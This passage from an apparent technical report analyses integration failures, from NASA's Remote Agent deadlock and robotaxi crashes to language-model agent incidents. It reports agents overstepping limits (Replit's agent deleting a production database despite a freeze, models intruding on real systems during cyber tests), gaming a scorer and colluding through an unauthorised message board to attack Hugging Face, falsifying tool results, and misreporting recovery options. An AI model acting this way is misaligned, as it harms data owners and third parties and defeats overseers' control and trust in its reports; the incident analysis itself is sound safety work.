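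*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes how Remote Agent's four components worked together. The mission manager stored the long-range goals and sent the planner those for the next few days, along with the executive's forecast of the spacecraft's state. The planner turned these goals into a schedule of tasks. If the goal was to work out the spacecraft's position, for example, the planner queried the navigation software for suitable asteroids, scheduled photographs of them and added the turns needed to point the camera. The executive broke each task into commands for the ordinary flight software. The diagnosis and recovery module, Livingstone, received a copy of every command, compared the sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft, and reported the state of each device to the executive.

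Livingstone and the planner also handled faults at two levels. If the camera failed to switch on, Livingstone inferred the most likely cause and recommended a repair, such as repeating the command, while the plan continued. If no repair worked, the executive abandoned the plan, put the spacecraft into a standby state and requested a new plan that allowed for the broken camera. The planner took 50 to 90 minutes to produce a plan.

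The developers had few chances to test all this on realistic hardware. The best test beds used spare flight equipment, could not run faster than real time and were in heavy demand. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the team could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of them. The team therefore did most of its testing on simpler simulators, including about 200 variations of the planner's goals and starting conditions, and used the realistic test beds mainly to check normal operation, timing and safety. The simulators exposed most of the bugs, although published accounts disagree about how many. Nayak and colleagues report over 800 in six months, while Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report 100 to 200 in 18 months in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

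The planner's tests covered every pair of parameter values and found many bugs. They could not reliably find one that emerged later, because it depended on three quantities at once: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next navigation session, and the length of the turn towards the first asteroid.

More problems appeared when the mission's managers had the main test shortened from six days to two. This removed the slack between activities, so the planner had to revise more of its choices and sometimes ran out of time before it found a plan. In Perrow's terms, the shorter schedule coupled the planner's tasks more tightly.

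Fixes were also risky because each one changed software the team had already tested. A review board rejected 18 of the 66 proposed changes, including six of the last ten. It often preferred to keep a known bug and avoid the conditions that triggered it.

### A deadlock that testing missed

The agent took control at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May. The planner's search soon followed a path the team had not seen on the ground. The spacecraft's list of asteroid goals differed from the test bed's, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem, but it still produced a correct plan. It later replanned successfully around a simulated fault in the camera's switch. At about 7:00 a.m. on Tuesday, the team noticed that the agent had not shut down the engine on schedule.

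Two threads in the executive, which are sequences of instructions that run concurrently, had stopped because each was waiting for the other. Havelund and colleagues published the faulty code for one of them. That thread, which can be called A, repeated these steps:

1. Check whether the count of signals from thread B has changed since A last recorded it. If it hasn't, wait for the next signal.
2. Record the new count.
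3. Send a signal to B.

The check was supposed to keep A from waiting for a signal that had already arrived. But checking the count and starting to wait were separate operations, and B could run between them. Suppose A checks the count and finds no new signal, then B sends one before A starts to wait. The count rises after A's check, and the signal has no effect because A isn't waiting yet. A then waits for the signal it missed, while B waits for A's next signal, which A will send only after it wakes up, so neither can continue.

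The remedy is a critical section, which prevents other threads from running between the check and the wait.

The error was hard to find because it occurred only if B's signal arrived in a very short interval. The two threads had run through this sequence thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock, and Havelund and colleagues report over 300 hours of system-level testing. Testers don't control the order in which threads run, which can change with the computer's other work. Even thousands of successes are weak evidence that a failure is too rare to matter. If the chance of a deadlock were one in 1,000 each time, 3,000 tests would have about a 5% chance of missing it. The next 1,000 repetitions would have a 63% chance of producing at least one deadlock.

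Model checking does not depend on luck in this way, because a model checker examines every order in which the threads in a simplified model of the software can run. In 1997, NASA researchers applied a model checker called SPIN to part of the executive and found five errors. In one, a monitoring program checked for changes and then waited for the next one, so it could miss a change that occurred in between. The researchers suggested a critical section there, but programmers made the same mistake in another part of the executive, which they wrote after the analysis ended, and that error later stopped the agent.

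Checking everything would have taken a lot of work. The researchers spent about 12 person-weeks reducing some 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, although each run of the checker then took no more than 20 seconds. They simplified the code by hand and did not prove that the model kept all the errors in the original.

After the deadlock, the same NASA group tried to find the cause over a weekend without being told where it was. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 lines, and others built a model of the suspicious part. By Sunday the checker had reproduced the deadlock. The test was only partly blind, since the group knew the failure involved communication between two processes, and several members recognised the pattern from 1997.

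This was an interaction failure between two threads, but both threads were inside the executive, so it would appear as a component failure on a diagram of the agent's four main components.

### How the experiment recovered

When the executive stopped, the agent had met about 70% of the experiment's objectives. The spacecraft was healthy, and the executive still accepted simple commands, which the team used to collect information before ending the run. The team found the cause by late Tuesday afternoon, then designed and tested a new six-hour scenario for the remaining objectives in about ten hours overnight.

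The team also wrote a fix, but the mission's managers didn't send it because it had been tested too little. They considered another deadlock unlikely during such a short run. The new scenario began on Friday morning and met the remaining objectives, even though some supporting software unexpectedly failed to confirm that the engine had changed state. The agent correctly responded by stopping the start-up sequence. Its record of the spacecraft was then wrong, but this did no harm.

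The Remote Agent needed people to diagnose the deadlock and choose new goals. But because the planner could turn those goals into detailed actions, the team could prepare a new experiment much faster than if it had needed to write every command. Planning made the agent harder to test, since nobody could list all the plans it might produce, but easier to redirect when something went wrong. Nayak and colleagues helped build the system, so they had an interest in emphasizing its flexibility, but the Friday run supports their claim.

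### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board had access to the car's detailed records, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the system detected.

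| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Stationary or along the lane beside the car |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car |
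| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. This was an error in the perception component, but it caused harm mainly through its effect on prediction. The software predicted an object's path from its type and its previous positions. Whenever the software changed her classification, it discarded those positions and treated her as a new object. It detected her for more than four seconds without recognising that she was crossing the road. If the predictor had kept the positions, it might have projected her path into the car's lane even with the wrong classification.

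The designers had also not planned for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators reported encountering them and Uber trained its staff to expect them.

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had been concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so they had programmed a one-second delay. The system did not brake during that second, which left time for it to verify the hazard and calculate another path, or for the human operator to take over. When the second ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within the system's braking limits. The system was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually in that situation, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

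Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the collision. The system also limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that, within those limits, a car that started braking 1.2 seconds before impact would still have hit her at over 30 mph. Most of the available time had already passed because the system failed to predict her path.

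The car, a Volvo, had factory-installed emergency braking that switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals. The brakes also had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. The companies turned one feature off to avoid this interaction, which was much like the feature interactions in telephone networks.

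Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own system active. The car avoided the woman in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British research centre, reproduced the crash on a test track, where Volvo's system either avoided the dummy or slowed the car substantially. After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict between the two systems by changing its radar frequency and working with Volvo on priority rules for the brakes, so that both systems could stay on.

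With Volvo's automatic emergency braking turned off, the car relied on its operator in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The contributing factors it listed include Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

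About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, which made it easier for an operator's inattention to go unnoticed. Its managers also rarely reviewed the video from the camera facing the operator. The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation, especially when it seldom fails. The one-second delay also depended on an alert operator. It was meant partly to give her time to take over, but the car did not signal that the delay had started.

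An attentive operator, active Volvo brakes or better path prediction might therefore have prevented the crash. In Uber's own simulation, software from September 2018 started braking more than four seconds before the time of the original impact and avoided the woman. But that software combined several improvements, so the result does not show how much each one contributed. An analyst who had to name one decisive error could reasonably choose perception, integration or supervision.

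### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

The car in Tempe had little time left once it recognised the danger, but a driverless taxi in San Francisco made its most harmful decision after it had already stopped. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of the taxi, which was operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also struck her. According to Fortune (2024), it stopped, then began to pull over with the woman pinned beneath it and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

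Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the technical causes. Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before the collision, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). But the software then classified the collision as a side impact, which triggered the pull-over manoeuvre.

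Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors that led the taxi to move on when it should have made an emergency stop. It did not detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb but had not detected this. One of its cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track her. Exponent found no problem with the sensors or the vehicle's maintenance.

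Pulling over can be a sensible response to a minor side impact, because it moves the car out of traffic, but it is dangerous when someone is under the car. The part of the software that chose the manoeuvre may have worked as designed, but it acted on a false description of the collision. In terms of Leveson's STAMP model, the controller's model no longer matched the process it controlled.

A final check that the space around and beneath the car was clear might have prevented the dragging, but only if it did not rely on the tracking that had just lost the woman. The taxi could also have stayed stopped until a person looked at the camera images. This would have blocked traffic but given people time to correct the mistake.

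The evidence is weaker than in the Tempe case. According to Koopman (2024), a safety analysis of the collision, the published investigation contains a 109-page legal report and an 86-page technical analysis with redactions. Stanford CIS (2024), a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, describes the redactions as heavy and notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants. The published findings establish the sequence of errors fairly well, but outsiders are less able to check why the software made them.

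Cruise's early communications also show why investigators need the original data. Fortune reports that the company initially told some regulators that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, but not that it had then dragged her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise says one of the state's reasons was that the company had not disclosed the second movement at a meeting the morning after the collision.

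### Waymo's cars in a power cut

A failure can also spread between cars that have no direct connection if they depend on the same people for help. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported the next day that some of Waymo's driverless taxis had stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

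Waymo's cars treat an unlit traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send support staff a request to confirm that this choice is safe. Stanford CIS quotes Waymo's explanation that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but also sent a surge of requests. The resulting backlog delayed some replies. IoT Insider reports that Waymo designed these procedures during its early deployment.

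The check is a reasonable safeguard when one signal fails, but during a power cut many cars need it at once. Suppose 20 staff each answer one request per minute, for a total of 1,200 an hour. If the cars send 1,500 requests an hour, the backlog grows by 300 an hour, and after two hours a new request has 600 ahead of it and must wait half an hour. This can happen without any car malfunctioning, and a test with one car at one dark signal would not reveal it.

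The waiting cars can then make the traffic worse. The Stanford commentary describes images of Waymo taxis blocking one another and points out that some cars might have to move before others can. A support worker who deals with each car separately might free them in the wrong order. The critical interactions here involved the support staff, the other taxis and the city's electricity supply, whereas in Tempe and in the Cruise collision they were within one vehicle and with its operator.

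Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. By 5 January 2026, the company was introducing an update that gave its cars more information about regional power cuts. This information could reduce unnecessary requests, but it would also add a dependency. A car might act on an outdated outage report.

The documentation of this case shows that the backlog contributed to the stoppages, but not how much it added to the city's congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of disabled signals. That is plausible, since dark signals slow human drivers too, but it is also the explanation most favourable to Waymo.

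### From the cause of one failure to a failure rate

A single case can be strong evidence of a cause if investigators can reproduce the failure or test what would have happened otherwise. The NASA group did this most convincingly, because its model checker produced a specific order of events that led to the deadlock. The Tempe simulations are less certain because they depend on assumptions about sensors and the woman's movements. Outsiders cannot yet test Waymo's explanation in a comparable way because they lack the number of requests, the number of staff and the times of the replies.

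Even a complete reconstruction of one failure does not show how often such failures happen. Uber's test cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. If the trips were independent and equally risky, the 95% confidence interval for the fatal crash rate would run from about one in two million trips to one in 9,000. The estimate of one in 50,000 is also biased upwards, because the route was chosen for this calculation on account of the crash. The NTSB's trip count does not show how often the software lost track of pedestrians without hitting them.

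Waymo's figure has the opposite gap, because it counts successful crossings but not the cars that stalled.

These cases also lack a fair comparison with simpler systems. Volvo's emergency braking was simpler than Uber's driving system and would probably have prevented the Tempe crash, but it needed a human driver to do everything else.

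## Case reports from language-model agents

The company that built a language-model agent usually investigates its failures. Its staff can read logs that outsiders can't, but the company also decides which failures to publish and how to describe them. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI have explained several failures in enough detail for readers to consider whether integration caused the behaviour, allowed a mistake to do more harm, or delayed its discovery.

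### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | In effect | Purpose | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | A less intelligent agent |
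| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper resumption | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| An instruction to write briefly | 16 to 20 April | Less text from a wordy new model | Worse programming |

The first change was a deliberate trade-off. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, and Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. Every component then worked as the engineers intended, so the problem came from their misjudging what users preferred rather than from integration.

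According to Anthropic, the changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. Only the first two overlapped, for 12 days, and the brevity instruction came six days after the second fix. Still, a user affected by all three would have had problems for nearly seven weeks, with one short break. Anthropic began investigating in early March but couldn't at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the agent reproduced the problems.

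### How the caching change erased reasoning

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history, which it sends with every request. This gives the model access to its reasoning behind previous edits and tool calls. To avoid processing the same text repeatedly, the server keeps a cached copy of the history and deletes it after a period of inactivity.

The change of 26 March concerned sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. By then the cached copy was gone, so the server would have to process the whole history again, and leaving out the old reasoning would make this cheaper. The engineers intended Claude Code to do two things when the user returned:

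1. Clear the old reasoning once.
2. Go back to sending the full reasoning history on later turns.

The second step never happened. Once a session had passed the one-hour limit, every later request made the model's API discard all but the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the message started a new turn, and the agent lost even its reasoning about the work in progress.

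If the traveller took a two-hour lunch break, the rebooking agent could still see afterwards that it had searched for a flight through Madrid, but not why it had rejected that flight. Its reasons for any new decision would also disappear after a turn or two.

The repeated deletions also prevented the server from reusing its cached copies, so a change meant to save computation probably increased it. Anthropic believes these cache misses explain separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too quickly.

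Anthropic describes the bug as lying at the intersection of Claude Code's context management, the API and the model's extended thinking. The harness failed to switch off a setting, so the bug could also be called a component failure, but its symptoms appeared in the model's decisions. The API followed the instruction it received, and the model worked with the history it was given. An engineer who tested the model alone would have found nothing wrong. The bug was an accidental counterpart to OpenAI's experiment with ARC-AGI-3, in which keeping the reasoning that a harness had discarded almost tripled a model's score.

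The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and trial use by employees. An hour of inactivity triggered the bug, so a test that finishes in a few minutes would never expose it.

Two unrelated experiments then hid the bug from the engineers. One ran only inside the company and affected how the server queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so even tests of the public version missed it. The engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause. The fault was a simple mistake, and integration did more to delay its discovery than to create it.

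Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the faulty code, giving them the other code repositories needed to understand the change. Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that a capable reviewer can find such faults if it sees both sides of the interface, but the evidence is a single bug that the engineers already knew about.

### A brevity instruction and a 3% drop

Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor, so engineers added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions the harness gives the model. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks and saw no decline on the evaluations it ran.

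After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

This case is closer to an interaction failure. The model followed a reasonable instruction, and Anthropic says the harm came from combining that instruction with other changes to the prompt. Removing one line at a time cannot measure this combined effect, just as removing only a monitor cannot show how it works with a retry procedure.

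A 3% drop is also hard to see. Suppose it means a fall from 70% to 67% of tasks, and engineers test each version with 500 independent attempts. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{500} + \frac{0.67 \times 0.33}{500}} \approx 0.029$$

Chance alone would often produce a difference of three points. Each version would need about 1,900 attempts for the drop to be twice its standard error. Testing both versions on the same tasks would reduce this number, but a small evaluation can easily miss a decline that thousands of users notice.

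### Faults in the servers that run Claude

Anthropic had struggled with a similar mix of complaints in August 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes faults below the harness, in the servers and compiled code that run the model.

The first fault began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were mistakenly sent to servers configured for a longer context window. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which divides requests among servers. The change unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the Claude Code users active during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

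The system also tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the server that had handled the first one. Some users therefore got repeated poor answers while others noticed nothing, which made the complaints seem contradictory.

The second fault, a misconfiguration on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

The third case shows how a correct repair can make a system worse. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and choosing among the most likely. In December 2024, engineers found that the most probable token was sometimes dropped, and they added a workaround. They later learned that some operations used different numerical precision and so ranked different tokens as most probable. In August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, thinking they no longer needed it. But the workaround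 had also been hiding a separate compiler bug, which sometimes made a fast approximate search for the most likely tokens return completely wrong results. The flight-ranking model that had adjusted to a faulty search tool had the same problem.

The compiler bug was hard to reproduce because its effect depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were enabled.

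Anthropic says its evaluations missed these faults partly because they were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final result can therefore pass a faulty system. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen the problems. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with an ordinary load-balancing change. Integration made the first fault about 20 times as common, uncovered the third, and delayed the diagnosis of all three.

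### The database that Replit's agent deleted

An agent that can change live data can do more harm than one that writes poor code. In July 2025, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin was running a 12-day experiment with Replit's programming agent when it deleted his live production database, even though he had declared a code freeze. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent wrote that it had violated explicit instructions.

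The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, he reported that the rollback had worked after all. He thought the agent might have invented its answer or lacked information about the recovery options (Fortune, 2025). If it lacked that information, part of the fault lay in the information the system gave the agent about its own tools.

The deletion and the false answer were the agent's errors, but they mattered so much only because of the system around the model. The freeze was evidently only an instruction, since nothing stopped the agent from disobeying it, and the agent could reach the production database while doing development work. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". The company began to separate development and production databases automatically and announced a planning-only mode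 for the agent. These measures limit the damage a destructive command can do, but they do not make the model less likely to choose one.

Integration therefore permitted the loss, but it is still unclear why the model issued the command. The agent's statement that it had "panicked instead of thinking" is poor evidence, because a model can write a plausible explanation of an earlier action without any record of what produced it. NDTV quotes Masad's promise of a postmortem, but the news reports rely on posts by him and Lemkin, which don't show what was in the agent's context when it acted.

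Similar losses have continued. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes how Claude, while updating page numbers, deleted a University of Chicago professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered them from Dropbox. The article also mentions a Claude agent that deleted a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. In October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server erased a finished season. These brief news accounts establish little about why the agents acted, but they do show that the damage from the same kind of error depends heavily on whether a copy survives elsewhere.

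### Tests that were connected to the internet

Companies that test a model's ability to attack computers switch off some of its usual safeguards, so they depend more on keeping the test environment closed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the environment was not closed. The models had to break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment. In six runs, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, usually having mistaken these for part of the exercise.

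Anthropic considers this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The open connection permitted the intrusions, and the false instruction probably made them more likely because it gave the models a reason to treat what they found as simulated. The models responded to the same fault in different ways. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but this never led it to stop. Mythos 5 considered that it might be acting on the real internet, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison, and each model faced a different exercise, so the apparent improvement in newer models may not reflect real progress.

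The six runs were among 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The review included every run in which the model could have obtained access, so this rate is not the chance that a model with an open connection will attack a real system.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search for incidents missed some transcripts and that staff found a fourth incident, from January 2026, among them. Staff then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. All four incidents occurred in tests from the same partner.

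An open connection doesn't make a test crash, so the failure went unnoticed until someone read the logs. Neither company knew about the connection before July, and Anthropic began its review only because OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. Dividing the work between two companies may also have delayed the discovery, since each could assume that the other had checked the network.

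### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without internet access. But the agents shared an internal service that supplied software packages and had its own connection to the outside. The service let them exchange messages and eventually reach the internet, parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

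In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report from METR and Redwood Research, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised message board. The agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. Greenblatt estimates that the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5%.

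Impossible tasks seem to have started much of the incident described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises. These 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also blames the models' persistence, their habit of cheating for a better score, their unauthorised communication and their readiness to adopt one another's goals. In its records, cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

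A wrong assumption about another component prolonged the attack. Most agents already had an answer that the automatic scorer would have accepted. But they had read a public description of the test, which said that the scorer also checked how an agent had found its answer, and OpenAI's version didn't do this. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main motive.

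The shared service permitted the attack by connecting agents that nobody meant to connect. Communication also changed what some agents did. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to act outside the scope of its task, then went ahead when another agent sent it the word "GO". Other agents read the message board and refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached goals that its members could not have reached alone, so integration was probably one cause of an attack on this scale. But integration doesn't explain the underlying tendency to get around restrictions, because OpenAI reports in its technical account that a single agent had tried to do so on 8 May, days before any message board existed.

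OpenAI had left out the system prompt, harness and automatic reviewer that it uses in its products, and these components might have prevented the attack. In a test after the incident, adding the ChatGPT harness and system prompt reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This is evidence that added components can make an agent safer, although OpenAI added the harness and prompt together and ran the test itself. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the safeguards.

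OpenAI also had several chances to discover the problem earlier:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test need not stop.
- On 4 July, the agents' heavy activity made the shared service fail. Engineers found that agents had taken control of it, repaired it, and resumed the tests on 7 July.

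The leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI connected the breach with its own agents. The monitoring had worked in June, but the first responders' findings did not reach the people who decided to restart the tests, so this was also an interface failure, between teams instead of programs.

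OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is a favourable test, because the company had improved the monitor using lessons from this incident.

### What outsiders can check

The independent investigation was unusually thorough for this field, but still limited. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could redact non-public information. They studied about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that the agents under study had deliberately falsified, though only on a small scale. Unlike the investigators of Deep Space 1, they therefore could not assume that the system under study had left its own records unaltered.

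Most cases come with far less information. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a list of 59 incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, compiled by Manifold Security, which sells protection against such incidents. Companies took a median of 70 days to disclose them. Only 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and 12% with the exact model and version. For the 76% without a full account of the root cause, an outsider cannot reliably tell a model error from an integration fault.

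METR has called for deeper investigations. According to The Decoder, these could take weeks or months and would examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access to its systems similar to what its own risk assessors have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish its findings about incidents without the company's prior approval, apart from limited redactions.

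## What developers do about integration failures, and how well it works

Companies rarely publish full accounts of their failures, but some tell researchers how they build and check their agents. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main survey results come from the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use.

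### Short runs, fixed workflows and human checks

In the survey, 68% of these agents take at most ten steps before a person steps in, and 47% take fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model determines only how each task is done. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox with automated tests.

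People also do much of the checking. Developers use human evaluation for 74% of the surveyed systems, a language model as a judge for 52%, and fixed rules for 42%. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark of their own and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates outages and proposes a repair, which an engineer carries out.

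Some teams remove dependencies altogether. Seventeen of the 20 teams wrote their own agent software instead of using a framework, partly because the basic loop is simple and a framework brings in a lot of other code. According to *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), Anthropic's 2024 guide to building agents recommends first testing whether a single model call, with retrieval and examples, can do the task.

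The percentages are rough. Every survey question was optional, and only 60 people answered the one about steps and 31 the one about evaluation. Even if the sample were random, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 56% to 79% for the first figure and 57% to 86% for the second. It was not random, because the researchers recruited through their own networks and events. They advise readers to treat the results as evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

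### Why developers restrict their agents

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues conclude that developers deliberately give up capability to keep control. This would make sense as a response to integration failures, because a fixed workflow has fewer paths to test, and a person who checks the work every few steps can stop an error before other components build on it. But a fixed workflow is less adaptable. For example, a rebooking workflow that can only search for flights can't suggest a train when the airport closes.

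The survey can't show that these restrictions make agents more reliable, because nobody measured the same systems without them. Other explanations also fit. Agents with simple jobs may be more likely to reach production. Many of the workflows copy business procedures that already had a fixed order, and some teams limited the number of steps to save time. The agents also used 2025 models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3.

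Habit may also affect how much autonomy users give agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed usage logs instead of asking developers. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of Claude Code's longest uninterrupted runs (the 99.9th percentile) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. New users let the agent act without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they apparently still supervised it, but in a different way.

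Human checks become harder to maintain as tasks get more complex. In Anthropic's sample of almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents, 87% of calls on the simplest tasks appeared to involve a person, compared with 67% on complex ones. Claude made these classifications and couldn't see any later review in a customer's own software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends matching human intervention to the risk and reversibility of each action, and relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

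A human check can also fail without anyone noticing, as it did with the operator in Tempe. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a record of what a reviewer accepted and rejected does not show whether the reviewer could tell good work from bad. An airline could test a reviewer by adding deliberately wrong bookings to the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches.

Some developers have given their agents more autonomy. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes an agent that proposes improvements to recommendation software. At first, engineers wrote the sequence in which it read, checked and repaired its proposals, but new kinds of input kept requiring new branches in the code. They then let the agent choose what to read and how to revise, while the harness kept control of permissions, budgets and output checks. With this freedom, the agent could keep reading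 without committing to a proposal, or reopen the whole investigation over a small criticism. The engineers therefore made it submit a complete proposal first and then fix only what the reviewer had objected to. Their experience suggests that developers can let an agent plan freely while strictly limiting its actions, although the paper's account of this change doesn't include a measurement of its effect on reliability.

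### Typed interfaces and contracts

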